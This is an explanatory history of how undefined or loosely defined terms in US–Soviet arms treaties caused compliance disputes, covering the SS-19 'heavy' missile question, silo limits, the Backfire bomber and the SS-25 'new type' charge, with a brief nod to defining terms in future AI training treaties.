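# Ambiguous definitions in US–Soviet arms treaties and the compliance disputes they caused

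## How the treaties set limits and handled disputed meanings

Between 1972 and 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded four major agreements on nuclear missiles and defences against them. Several of the limits rested on terms that the negotiators left undefined, defined loosely, or defined in a way that the other side could hardly check. These terms included a "heavy" missile, a "new type" of missile, a radar for early warning, and a test "in an ABM mode" (ABM stands for anti-ballistic missile, a defence against strategic missiles). Each government later questioned the other's compliance, and many of the disputes were about what a term covered. One reason to study these definitions is that a treaty limiting the training of AI systems would also have to define its terms, such as "training compute" and "capability".

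### The four agreements

- The SALT I Interim Agreement of May 1972 (SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) froze the number of launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that fire long-range missiles. Under the text in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement* (1972), neither side could start building fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. Submarines could carry at most 710 launchers on the American side and 950 on the Soviet side. Congress approved the agreement for a term of five years, and when the term ran out both governments declared that they would go on observing the limits.
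- The ABM Treaty of the same day let each side defend two areas, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles at each. It also restricted radars and banned mobile, sea-based, air-based and space-based systems. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, records that a protocol of 1974 cut the two areas to one. The treaty had no end date, and both sides ratified it. It lapsed in June 2002, when the United States withdrew.
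- SALT II, of June 1979, capped each side's long-range missile launchers and bombers at 2,400. The United States never ratified it. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the chance of ratification, but Presidents Carter and Reagan both promised to keep to the terms as long as Moscow did. Washington dropped that promise in 1986.
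- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 eliminated land-based missiles, both ballistic and cruise, with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. Both sides ratified it, and it allowed inspectors onto the other side's missile bases. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

### Why the limits fell on launchers

Before the INF Treaty, neither side had inspectors on the other's soil, which restricted what the SALT negotiators could limit. Sidney Graybeal, a former CIA missile analyst who handled compliance questions with the Soviets from 1973 to 1976, explained the history in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the declassified record of a secret hearing. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers. Checking it would have taken extensive inspection on the ground, and the Soviet Union refused on those grounds.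 Graybeal suspected another reason, which was that the Soviet Union was well behind at the time and did not want to negotiate from weakness. Around 1966 American planners turned from missiles to launchers, because they could watch launchers from a distance. A silo takes a long time to dig and stays in place, whereas a missile can be stored in any large shed.

The treaties' term for a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts was "national technical means of verification." Satellites photographed silo fields and shipyards, radars followed test flights, and listening posts picked up telemetry, the data that a missile radios to the ground while it flies. In Article V of the Interim Agreement, each side promised not to interfere with the other's technical means, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded them. The promise on concealment did not require either side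 to change its current practices in construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul.

The method produced good but imperfect counts. Once the Soviet Union had more than 740 launchers on submarines, it had to scrap an older launcher for each new one. In 1975 the CIA expected Moscow to report 6 launchers above the 740 threshold. Moscow reported 23 above it, and the CIA then confirmed the Soviet figure.

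Determining what an object was for was harder than counting it. In 1973 American intelligence found silos of an unfamiliar design under construction at Soviet missile fields. If they were for missiles, they clearly violated Article I. The Soviets said they were hardened launch-control posts. After the two sides discussed the matter through 1975 and 1976 and more intelligence came in, the United States accepted the Soviet explanation as true and closed the matter in early 1977.

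### Articles, agreed statements and one-sided statements

The delegations supplemented the articles of the SALT agreements with agreed statements, common understandings and unilateral statements. What a term committed either side to depended on which of these texts it appeared in.

The limit on silo size depended on three kinds of text. An article of the Interim Agreement let both sides modernise their missiles and launchers. The heads of the two delegations then initialled an agreed statement that silo dimensions would not be "significantly increased" in the process. Because this left "significantly" undefined, they added a common understanding in which Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, stated that the phrase meant an increase of no more than 10–15 percent, and his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, replied that this matched the Soviet understanding. Graybeal treated articles,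 agreed statements and common understandings as equally binding. Agreed statements and common understandings differed mainly in form, and they differed even less in SALT II, where Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed both sets themselves, according to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

Negotiators usually made a unilateral statement when the talks had failed to settle a point. In May 1972 the American delegation gave up trying to ban mobile ICBM launchers and declared that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. It also stated its definition of a "heavy" missile unilaterally, and the Soviet SS-19 later exceeded it. The Soviets made such statements too. Semenov claimed a right to build more submarines if America's NATO allies built more, and Smith rejected the claim twice in the last three days of the talks.

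By 1979, senators considering SALT II were asking how much these statements were worth. John Glenn complained that administration officials had described Soviet silence as a form of consent. Graybeal told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that silence did not mean consent and left the other side the greatest freedom to act later. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, thought the statements were useful for telling the Soviets what the United States had in mind, but he agreed that they did not bind the Soviets. Senator Jacob Javits identified one case where a statement could matter. If the United States announced that it would itself do something, such as share nuclear information with its allies, and the Soviets ratified anyway, they could hardly complain afterwards that they had not been warned. Graybeal accepted this point, which applies only to statements a state makes about its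 own conduct.

The unilateral statements did mislead their American audience. Graybeal recalled being asked in Congress whether the SS-19, even if it broke no rule, broke the agreement "as presented to Congress". Officials had at times given the impression that the unilateral statement was binding. Legislators therefore believed the limit was tighter than the one the Soviets had signed, and some of the later anger about Soviet cheating came from that belief.

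### The rules for reading a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out international law's general rules for interpreting disputed terms. Article 31 starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, the annexes and any agreement that all the parties made in connection with concluding the treaty. A document from one party counts as context only if the others accepted it as related to the treaty. Readers must also take account of the parties' later agreements about meaning, and of later practice that shows they agree. If the parties meant a word in a special sense, that sense prevails.

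After interpreting a treaty under Article 31, a reader may turn to the negotiating record. Article 32 allows the reader to use the preparatory work and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty to confirm the meaning already reached. The reader may use them to determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

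The SALT layers fit this scheme fairly well. Agreed statements and common understandings are part of the context. A unilateral statement that the other side refused belongs only to the negotiating record. It may even hurt the state that made it, because it is evidence that the two sides discussed a meaning and did not adopt it. The rules are weakest where negotiators left a term open because they could not agree. The ordinary meaning of an adjective does not supply a limit in cubic metres, and the negotiating record shows only that the two sides had not agreed on one.

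Strictly, the convention did not govern these agreements. Under Article 4, it applies only to treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them, and the United States has never joined. The American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), a guide for judges, quotes the State Department as saying that the United States signed the convention in 1970, that the Senate has not consented, and that the government regards many of the provisions as customary law, which binds states without a signature. Lawyers could therefore still invoke many of the same rules as customary law.

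Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not become a party. The Reagan administration held that this duty ended for SALT II in 1981, when it told Moscow that it would not ratify the treaty. From then on, SALT II depended on the two governments' political promises.

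### The Standing Consultative Commission

The two governments discussed compliance disputes in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), a private US–Soviet body that they created under Article XIII of the ABM Treaty and also used for the Interim Agreement. No court could rule on these disputes. The SCC's mandate covered "questions concerning compliance" and related "situations which may be considered ambiguous". The second phrase let a government ask about something odd without first alleging a violation.

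Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers to the commission, which met in Geneva at least twice a year from May 1973. On the American side, intelligence agencies reported an activity, an interagency group compared it with the treaty text, and the President decided whether to raise a complaint. Graybeal had the impression that Soviet answers came from an equally high level. The commission could exchange explanations, record understandings and write detailed procedures, which took effect when both governments signed them, but it could not rule on anything.

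The Standing Consultative Commission's regulations required it to meet in private and to publish nothing about its proceedings without the consent of both commissioners. Buchheim credited the rule with making the exchanges candid. He also thought Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in a closed room, including the word "cheating", but resented such language in public. Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out that privacy left American voters to weigh newspaper reports of violations against general assurances. The two governments also disagreed about the rule. Graybeal said the negotiating record made clear that the rule gave neither commissioner a veto over what Washington chose to release. Moscow objected when Washington published a paper on SALT compliance in February 1978.

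According to a State Department report printed with the hearing, the United States had raised eight questions and the Soviet Union six by July 1979. Graybeal listed only five Soviet questions; the sixth, about American early-warning radars, came in October 1978, almost two years after he left the commission. The similar totals are weak evidence of which side behaved better. Buchheim told the senators that the Soviets insisted on a roughly equal number of topics, and Graybeal thought only one of their complaints was real.

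The Soviet complaint concerned the ban on deliberate concealment. From 1973, American crews working on Minuteman missile silos covered them with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet for ten days to four weeks. The Soviets called this concealment. The Americans said the shelters kept the weather out and that the treaty banned only deliberate concealment. Neither side could prove what the shelters were intended to do. In 1977 the United States cut them to nearly half their size while denying any breach, but the Soviets said they still blocked the view. The Americans stopped using them in May 1979. A common understanding in SALT II then banned any shelter over an ICBM silo that impeded verification, whatever its purpose.

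Buchheim, speaking for an administration that wanted the Senate to approve SALT II, concluded that in every case either the Soviets had stopped the activity in question or new information had resolved American concerns. Melvin Laird, a former defense secretary, was meanwhile telling readers of *Reader's Digest* that Moscow had flagrantly violated its treaties. Graybeal, retired by then and speaking for himself, knew of one clear violation, which was of a procedure. Rules drafted by the SCC gave each side four months to dismantle a launcher it was replacing, and early in 1976 the Soviets were late on 41 launchers. They admitted this before the Americans could raise it, and agreed to send no more of the replacement submarines on sea trials until they had caught up. The State Department reported that they caught up by their new deadline of 1 June, but the columnist Jack Anderson, citing CIA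 documents, wrote that they did so in October.

### Three kinds of dispute

Compliance disputes differ in their causes and remedies, even though most look the same at first. One government photographs or intercepts something, and the other replies that the treaty allows it.

Sometimes the two sides have not agreed on what a term means. Both may know a missile's size to within a few percent and still disagree about whether it is "heavy". Settling this requires a definition both sides accept rather than better satellites, but they may already have tried and failed to agree on one.

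In other cases the definition was exact but the facts were hard to verify. SALT II set the minimum range of an ICBM at 5,500 km, but a missile's range cannot be determined from a photograph and is not entirely fixed. The State Department's report noted that engineers could extend the range of the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile that fell short of the ICBM threshold, by lightening its load or adding a stage. The department relied on detecting the flight tests that such a change would require. More precise wording would not have made the range easier to verify, though test data or inspectors might have.

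In other cases, a government knowingly breaks a rule that both sides understand and describes its conduct as something the treaty permits. The best-known example is the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which Moscow for years called a space-tracking station. A tighter definition can make such a false description harder to defend, but confusion about the wording does not cause the breach.

The accuser often cannot tell at the time whether an explanation is true or a cover story. In 1973 the Soviet claim that the disputed structures were launch-control posts sounded like a cover story, and Washington took more than three years to satisfy itself that the claim was true.

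## Categories without an agreed boundary: the "heavy" missile and the heavy bomber

Article II of the Interim Agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for modern "heavy" ones, but the negotiators defined neither word. Nobody doubted that the Soviet SS-9 was heavy and the SS-11 light (the "SS" numbers are American designations). The SS-9 was the largest and most powerful missile in the Soviet force in 1972, according to the introduction to the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement*. The dispute arose over the SS-19, a missile of intermediate size that the Soviet Union first tested eleven months after signing the agreement.

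The United States worried about missile size because a larger missile can generally deliver more weight. This weight, called throw-weight, includes the warheads in their reentry vehicles, the device that releases them and any aids to penetrating defences. In the 1970s both countries were dividing it among several warheads aimed at separate targets, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which SALT I did not limit. Pavel Podvig, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), attributes the rise in the number of Soviet ICBM warheads to MIRVs, which had a greater effect because Soviet missiles were relatively large.

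The Defense Department's official history *SALT II* describes the resulting fear that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with large throw-weights might destroy the American Minuteman missiles in their silos in a surprise attack. In 1972, however, the Joint Chiefs of Staff judged that such a strike with the SS-9 would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and the Air Force thought others were exaggerating the danger. National Security Council analysts added that American submarines could retaliate even if the Minuteman force was lost. The Office of the Secretary of Defense took the threat more seriously and pressed for limits on throw-weight.

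### The definition Moscow refused

Graybeal, who took part in the talks, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that American negotiators had tried to define a "heavy" missile as any above 70 cubic metres, roughly the size of the SS-11. The Soviet delegation answered that the two sides could do without an agreed definition. Graybeal thought the Soviets took this position because they already knew how big the SS-19 would be.

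The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), though far more hostile to the agreement than Graybeal, similarly concluded that the gaps in the text were deliberate and protected weapons the Soviets were developing. Neither source had direct evidence of Soviet motives, but the explanation is plausible because a missile that flew in April 1973 must have had most of its dimensions settled by May 1972.

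The Americans had some warning. Senator Charles Percy said at the hearing that the Soviets had announced a missile halfway in size between the SS-11 and the SS-9. Graybeal replied that the information came from a conversation between two advisers and was not an official Soviet statement, but he agreed that the delegation had expected new and probably larger missiles.

At the Moscow summit, Brezhnev briefly accepted a limit on the missiles themselves. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records his talk with President Nixon on 23 May 1972. Nixon said that a critic in the Senate could claim that "modernization" allowed the Soviets to double a missile's size. He proposed to answer this with a unilateral American statement limiting growth to 15 percent. Brezhnev disliked the idea because it would look like one agreement in Moscow and another in Washington. He preferred a joint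 rule against any significant increase in silos or missiles, and he suggested a percentage because the wording was "very vague". Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, restated the rule in terms of the volume of both silos and missiles. Brezhnev summed up the understanding the same way and left only the percentage for his colleagues to consider.

Two days later the wording no longer mentioned the missile and covered only silos. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* for 25 May records Kissinger arguing over it with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, and Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Council of Ministers. Kissinger had just accepted a Soviet draft under which silos would not grow at all. Gromyko then proposed that they would not grow "substantially", which he called a concession in America's favour. Kissinger, who had already cleared the stricter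 version with his government, complained that the Soviets were withdrawing from an agreed position.

Smirnov also resisted putting a number on the limit. He thought it inappropriate to be "over-specific" in such a big document, and asked what the two sides would do about an increase of 15½ percent. The next day the delegations nevertheless settled on the agreed statement about silo dimensions, which defined "significantly" as 10–15 percent.

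Brezhnev may not have understood what he was conceding on 23 May. He told Nixon that the experts in Helsinki knew the finer points better than he did. But his version would have made a large difference. By the Heritage Foundation's figures, the SS-11 had a volume of 69 cubic metres and the SS-19 about 100, roughly 45 percent more. A 15 percent limit on increases in volume would have allowed only about 79 cubic metres.

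The American delegation instead issued a unilateral statement. A message reproduced by Smith, in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, shows that a draft existed by 23 May, the day Brezhnev asked Nixon not to make one. In the final version, which the National Academies print with the agreement, the delegation regretted that the Soviets would not agree on a definition. It declared that the United States would treat as heavy any ICBM with "a volume significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM now operational". This was also vague, because the delegation left out the figure of 70 cubic metres and did not put a percentage on "significantly". The statement failed because the Soviets had never accepted it. Its vagueness hardly mattered in practice, since an increase of 45 percent is significant on most readings.

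### How much a silo could grow

The binding limit on size therefore applied to the silo. NATO (1973) described silo size as the one important exception to the 1972 agreements' lack of limits on missile quality. How strict the limit was depended on how a reader interpreted "dimensions".

A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume is π/4 × diameter² × depth. Increasing only the depth by 15 percent increases the volume by 15 percent. Increasing only the diameter by 15 percent increases the volume by about 32 percent, and increasing both by 15 percent increases it by about 52 percent. The common understanding also gave the limit as "10-15 percent" without making clear which figure was the maximum.

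| What is enlarged | Added volume at 10 percent | Added volume at 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Depth only | 10 percent | 15 percent |
| Diameter only | 21 percent | 32 percent |
| Depth and diameter | 33 percent | 52 percent |

The sentence could therefore allow from 10 to 52 percent more volume. Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation, told Congress in 1972 that the background to the negotiations made the meaning clear. According to the Heritage Foundation, he said that the 15 percent could be used in one dimension or spread over two, but not used in full in both. That reading was sensible, but the delegations had not written it down.

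Silo volume sets only a loose limit on missile volume. A missile that ignites inside its silo needs room around it for the exhaust. A "cold launch" uses compressed gas to push the missile out before its engine fires, so the missile can fill more of the space. The Heritage Foundation quotes the defence analyst Colin Gray, who estimated that cold launch could raise the usable diameter by up to 50 percent. A missile of the same length but 50 percent wider would have 2.25 times the volume and fit in the same silo. Gray concluded that the rule did not meaningfully restrain the size of light missiles.

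The Soviet Union did not need cold launch for the SS-19, which ignited in its silo in the conventional way. American intelligence found no sign that the Soviets had enlarged the silos beyond the permitted 10–15 percent. During the summit, Brezhnev had said irritably, "You cannot put large missiles into small holes" (transcript quoted in Aftergood 2010, *SALT and the Classic Era of Arms Control*). Graybeal confirmed that the silo rule kept the SS-9 out of SS-11 silos, as intended. However, a missile 45 percent larger than the SS-11 could still fit.

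SALT II replaced the percentage limit on increases in silo dimensions with one on increases in volume. Neither side could increase a silo's original internal volume by more than 32 percent, but each could choose how to divide the increase between depth and diameter (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). "Original" meant the silo's volume on 26 May 1972, or on the day it became operational if that was later.

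The new figure matches the increase in volume when only a silo's diameter grows by 15 percent. It ruled out the 52 percent reading but allowed a greater increase in depth, up to 32 percent if the diameter stayed the same. This was a much better rule because two people with the same measurements would get the same answer, but by then the Soviet Union had already deployed the SS-19 in its silos.

### The complaint about the SS-19

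Senator Percy asked why American officials had waited almost two years after the first SS-19 test to raise the missile with the Soviets. Raymond McCrory, who led the CIA's SALT support staff, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that his analysts had needed time to work out the missile's volume with any precision. Graybeal added that officials had also disagreed about how to approach the problem.

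The United States finally brought the matter to the Standing Consultative Commission early in 1975, complaining that the SS-19 was inconsistent with the American unilateral statement. According to the State Department, the aim was to stress the importance Washington attached to the distinction between light and heavy missiles. The discussion soon stopped because the SALT II delegations were already negotiating a definition. Graybeal thought it unwise to bargain over one issue in two places, since "you are likely to buy the same horse twice". An American paper accompanying the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) still listed the definition as unresolved that November.

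The State Department found in 1978, and again in 1979, that the SS-19 did not violate the Interim Agreement. This finding is hard to fault, because the article gave no measurement for a "heavy" missile, the Soviets had openly rejected the American one, and the silos appeared to be within their limit. Even Gray, a severe critic of Soviet conduct, wrote that the SS-19 violated only a unilateral American understanding.

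Article IV of the agreement expressly allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles. This weakens what would be the best argument for a violation, that if Article II was meant to stop the growth of Soviet missiles, replacing light missiles with ones 45 percent larger defeated its purpose. The argument also doesn't justify drawing the line at 70 cubic metres rather than at 100 or just below the SS-9.

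Many in Congress had expected more, partly because officials had let them think that the unilateral statement was binding. Kissinger had also assured a Senate hearing in 1972 that a "safeguard" prevented silos from growing by more than 10 to 15 percent. The Heritage Foundation concluded that American policymakers had really believed the Soviets could not fit a significantly larger missile into an SS-11 silo.

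Graybeal disputed this. He said the silo rule did not solve the SS-19 problem and "no one should have dreamed that it solved it". He was defending an agreement he had helped to negotiate, but the record supports his account of what the delegation knew. The delegation began its own statement by regretting that Moscow had refused to agree on a definition, and the White House released that statement with the other texts.

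### SALT II drew the line at the SS-19

SALT II kept the ban on converting light launchers into heavy ones and finally defined the difference. A heavy ICBM was one whose launch-weight or throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM either side had deployed when they signed. The two governments recorded that the SS-19 was the heaviest light ICBM on both measures.

The SS-19, which had caused the dispute, thus became the largest missile allowed in its class. Senator Percy described this as accepting the Soviet definition, and he had a point. The American definition of 1972 would have made every SS-19 in a converted SS-11 silo illegal, while the 1979 treaty allowed them all. The Soviet Union declared 608 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs when it signed, all for the SS-17, the SS-18 or the SS-19. A size limit below the SS-19 would have required Moscow to withdraw missiles it had already deployed,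 and the United States had little to offer in exchange.

Washington did get a firm limit at that size, which left no gap between the two categories for another intermediate missile to occupy. The treaty used the same line to bar both sides from building submarine missiles heavier than the SS-19 or mobile launchers for heavy ICBMs. It also barred any new ICBM from exceeding the SS-18, the successor to the SS-9, in launch-weight or throw-weight. According to the American Presidency Project text, the Soviets had tested the SS-19 with up to six reentry vehicles and the SS-18 with up to ten.

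Launch-weight was easy to define as the weight of the fully loaded missile at launch. Throw-weight was harder, because the device that releases and aims the warheads may have its own engine, and a device with a powerful enough engine is really another rocket stage. For some of these devices, the negotiators set a threshold of 1,000 metres per second. A device that could add more than that to the speed of its reentry vehicles did not count as part of the throw-weight.

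The treaty did not, however, give the SS-19's weight in kilograms. The United States announced that it would limit its own planned light ICBM to a launch-weight of 90,000 kg and a throw-weight of 3,600 kg. Senator Glenn took these to be the SS-19's weights, but McCrory corrected him, saying that the United States had not described them as such. Glenn told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the Soviets had stayed silent about the American numbers, and that he feared a repetition of 1972, with the United States relying on a figure that the Soviets had never accepted.

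The comparison is only partly fair, because in 1972 the two sides had no agreed boundary at all. In 1979 they agreed to use a particular missile as the boundary, though its weight remained uncertain. Better intelligence or an exchange of data could reduce that uncertainty, but neither could have settled what "heavy" meant in 1972. The American figures also described what the United States itself would build, and Graybeal thought such unilateral statements could be useful.

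Using a real missile as the standard still had a weakness, because only its owner could weigh it. The Soviets could also gradually make the SS-19 heavier and claim that the limit had risen with it. The treaty guarded against this by fixing the comparison at the date of signature, and a separate rule on "new types" limited changes in an existing missile's weight to 5 percent.

### The Backfire bomber

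SALT II also limited heavy bombers, and again the negotiators had no general test of what made one heavy. They listed the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev as heavy bombers. A future type would count if it could perform a heavy bomber's mission in a manner "similar or superior" to these aircraft. The two sides left the Standing Consultative Commission to settle the criteria and apply them case by case. Graybeal said in 1979 that officials in Washington were having trouble agreeing on criteria among themselves and had not yet tried to negotiate any with the Soviets.

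The list was easy to apply to the aircraft on it, but the parties still needed exceptions. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft as tankers and promised to give them "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed they could not do a heavy bomber's job. The parties also exempted the existing form of the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft closely related to the Tupolev-95.

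The difficult case was the Tupolev-22M, which the Americans called Backfire. The treaty did not list it as a heavy bomber. The Heritage Foundation had warned in 1978 that the Soviets might use it to get around the new agreement unless it counted under the common ceiling. The Soviet Union declared 1,398 ICBM launchers, 950 submarine launchers and 156 heavy bombers as of November 1978, a total of 2,504. The ceiling would have required it to come down to 2,400 when the treaty took effect and to 2,250 by the end of 1981. For every Backfire counted as a heavy bomber, it would have had to give up another missile launcher or bomber.

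The two leaders dealt with Backfire outside the treaty. On 16 June 1979, two days before they signed, Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement that the aircraft was a medium-range bomber. He promised that the Soviet Union would not increase the bomber's radius of action enough for it to strike American territory, and said that it did not intend to give the bomber that ability in any other way, including in-flight refuelling. He promised not to raise the production rate and confirmed it would not exceed 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering the agreement on the basis of these commitments and considered them essential to it.

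This was a stronger assurance than the 1972 statement on heavy missiles, because in 1979 the Soviet leader made a promise about his own country's aircraft and the American president said he was relying on it. In the earlier statement, the United States had announced how it would judge Soviet conduct, and the Soviets had disagreed.

The promise on production contained a number that American intelligence could try to check. The promise on range was much harder to check because it gave no figure for the existing radius, and the part about refuelling concerned Soviet intentions. The production limit also allowed a large force. At 30 aircraft a year, the Soviet Union could have built about 195 more Backfires before the treaty was due to expire at the end of 1985, more than the 156 heavy bombers it had declared.

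## Change measured from an old baseline: "new types" of missile in SALT II

SALT II's line between light and heavy ICBMs limited missile size, but it did not stop either side from replacing an old light missile with a better one of similar size. To limit such replacements, Article IV(9) barred both sides from flight-testing or deploying "new types" of ICBM, except for one light missile each.

This time the negotiators defined "new type" in percentages, but the rule still led to a long dispute over the Soviet SS-25. Whether a missile was new depended on how it compared with an earlier one, and American intelligence had incomplete data on the missile that Moscow chose as the baseline.

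### The tests for a new type

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) took as its baseline the ICBMs that the two sides had flight-tested by 1 May 1979. A later missile counted as a new type if it differed from them in any one of these respects:

- the number of stages
- the propellant of any stage, meaning whether it was liquid or solid
- the length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, by more than 5 percent

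A missile that stayed within all these limits counted as a modernised version of an old one, and its owner could deploy it without using up the exception. The baseline was always May 1979, so neither side could add 5 percent, call the result an existing type and then add another 5 percent.

The list left out a good deal, including guidance, warhead accuracy and whether the missile was launched from a silo or a truck, so changes to these did not make a missile new. (A protocol printed by the American Presidency Project banned mobile ICBM launchers, but only for a limited period.) *Charges of Treaty Violations* (Federation of American Scientists, 1984), by John Pike and Jonathan Rich, explains that the Carter administration first wanted to forbid nearly all modifications, including changes to guidance and reentry vehicles. The Soviets objected, as did the Pentagon, which was planning its own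 improvements. The negotiators settled on 5 percent in 1978 because smaller changes would be hard to detect by photography and remote monitoring.

After the two sides had agreed on how much a missile could change, the Soviet delegation suggested applying the limit only to increases. This would have allowed any number of new missile designs, provided they were smaller than the old ones. The final text also counted reductions, except when a missile flew with fewer reentry vehicles or decoys than before and correspondingly less propellant.

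The single permitted new type was also a compromise. The United States first proposed a ban on all new types, which the Soviets refused. Washington then wanted room for its planned ten-warhead missile, the MX, while Moscow wanted a single-warhead successor to the SS-11 and proposed that any new type carry only one warhead. The Soviets later offered to accept a complete ban, but by then the Americans were no longer interested. Most Carter officials believed the final rule would force Moscow to choose between a new single-warhead missile and a new multiple-warhead one. But in the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), Ralph Earle, the last head of the American delegation, called the rule only "a gesture" toward the limits on quality Washington had hoped for.

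For the one new type, the negotiators specified how to establish a baseline. Every missile of that type had to have the same number of stages and the same propellants as the first one launched. Its designers could alter its size and weight during early testing. After the 25th launch, or the last launch before deployment if that came sooner, its dimensions and weights could change by no more than 5 percent. Over the last twelve of those launches, no measurement could differ by more than 10 percent between any two launches. This would give the other side a dozen fairly consistent flights from which to work out the baseline.

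SALT II gave no length or weight for any older missile, and it let each government decide which older missile it was modernising.

### The half-weight rule

Another provision froze the number of reentry vehicles on each existing type of ICBM at the most it had carried in a flight test. This left a possible way around the limits on MIRVs, because a country could test a missile with one light reentry vehicle and later use the spare lifting capacity to add warheads. Missiles with a "bus", which aims and releases reentry vehicles after the main engines burn out, were a particular worry.

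The two sides therefore agreed that on an existing type of missile with a bus and a single reentry vehicle, the reentry vehicle had to account for at least half the throw-weight. They chose this figure because, according to the Federation of American Scientists, reentry vehicles made up about half the throw-weight on most Soviet and American missiles. The bus, guidance system, propellant and decoys made up the rest.

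Half was a sensible threshold because two reentry vehicles that each take up 50 percent of a missile's throw-weight leave nothing for the bus. At 40 percent each, two leave 20 percent for everything else, which is very tight. At 20 percent each, two leave more than half the throw-weight.

Missiles with a single reentry vehicle and no bus had a looser limit. The reentry vehicle had to weigh at least as much as the lightest one that the same country had tested on a MIRVed ICBM. Both limits applied only to missile types that had flown by May 1979.

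### The SS-25 and its supposed ancestor

In late October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, an ICBM with multiple warheads, from its range at Plesetsk. It notified the United States that this was its one new type. On 8 February 1983 it tested another missile from Plesetsk, the SS-25, which American documents of the time called the SS-X-25 (the X stood for experimental). This missile had three solid-fuel stages, carried one warhead and could move by road. When the United States asked what it was, the Soviet Union said it was a modernised SS-13.

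The Soviet Union first tested the obscure SS-13 in 1965 and deployed only 60, after trouble with the guidance system and the solid-fuel motors. Like the SS-25, it had three solid-fuel stages, so the SS-25 satisfied the two tests that were easiest to check. The dispute was therefore about size and weight, mostly throw-weight. Pike and Rich thought the Soviets had probably seen the SS-13 as a loophole when they agreed to the rule. Pike and Rich had no direct evidence, though the Soviet attempt to exempt smaller missiles suggests that the Soviets wanted to be able to build a second new type.

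American officials became more confident over time that the Soviets had committed a violation. In March 1983, after an interagency review, President Reagan said it was "difficult to establish and have hard and fast evidence" of one. The following January, the White House (1984) told Congress that the evidence was "somewhat ambiguous" but that the SS-25 was a "probable violation" of the limit on new types. A year later, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) dropped the word "probable" and cited "convincing evidence" from two years of Soviet tests.

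In 1986 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put the SS-25's throw-weight 50 percent above the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference, according to The Washington Post. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile's throw-weight and overestimated the new one's. The Soviet Union could have supported his claim by publishing both figures, but it did not disclose its missiles' specifications.

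The public exchanges were less technical. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*, the Soviet government called the charges mythical and denied that a second new missile existed. A Soviet diplomat quoted in Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* argued that Washington had no right to complain, since it was considering a second new missile of its own, the single-warhead Midgetman. This was a fair point about American intentions but not about compliance, because the rule covered flight-testing and deployment, and the Midgetman was still far from its first test.

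Meanwhile the Soviet Union was deploying the missile. In the spring of 1985 it told the Standing Consultative Commission that it had 18 mobile launchers in place. That October, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the missile "an unquestionable violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*. By June 1986 he counted 72.

American officials had stopped asking Moscow to correct the violation. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) gives their instructions for the commission's autumn session. The officials were to describe the violation as irreversible, because nobody could erase the knowledge gained from the tests, reserve the right to respond in proportion, and then drop the subject.

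### Two charges, in the alternative

The United States made two accusations about the SS-25. The main one was that the missile was a second new type. The other was that even if it counted as an old type, as the Soviets claimed, its reentry vehicle weighed less than half its throw-weight.

The two charges could not both succeed. The half-weight rule covered only types that had flown by May 1979, so it applied to the SS-25 only if the missile was a version of the SS-13. Lawyers often make alternative charges like these, and here the second had a practical advantage. The Americans could show a breach of the half-weight rule with only two weights from the missile they were watching, whereas to show that the missile was new, they had to know the weight of a missile from the 1960s.

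The United States had little data on the reentry vehicle's share of the missile's throw-weight. The White House based its 1984 finding on "the one test for which data are available". Earlier reports had put the share at 40 to 50 percent, not far below the 50 percent minimum. The Soviets said it was more than 50 percent, and hinted that in testing they had replaced the reentry vehicle with a lighter package of instruments. When Pike and Rich wrote in March 1984, the missile had flown only four or five times, too few for the United States to judge the Soviet claim. The 1985 finding repeated the charge without citing further tests.

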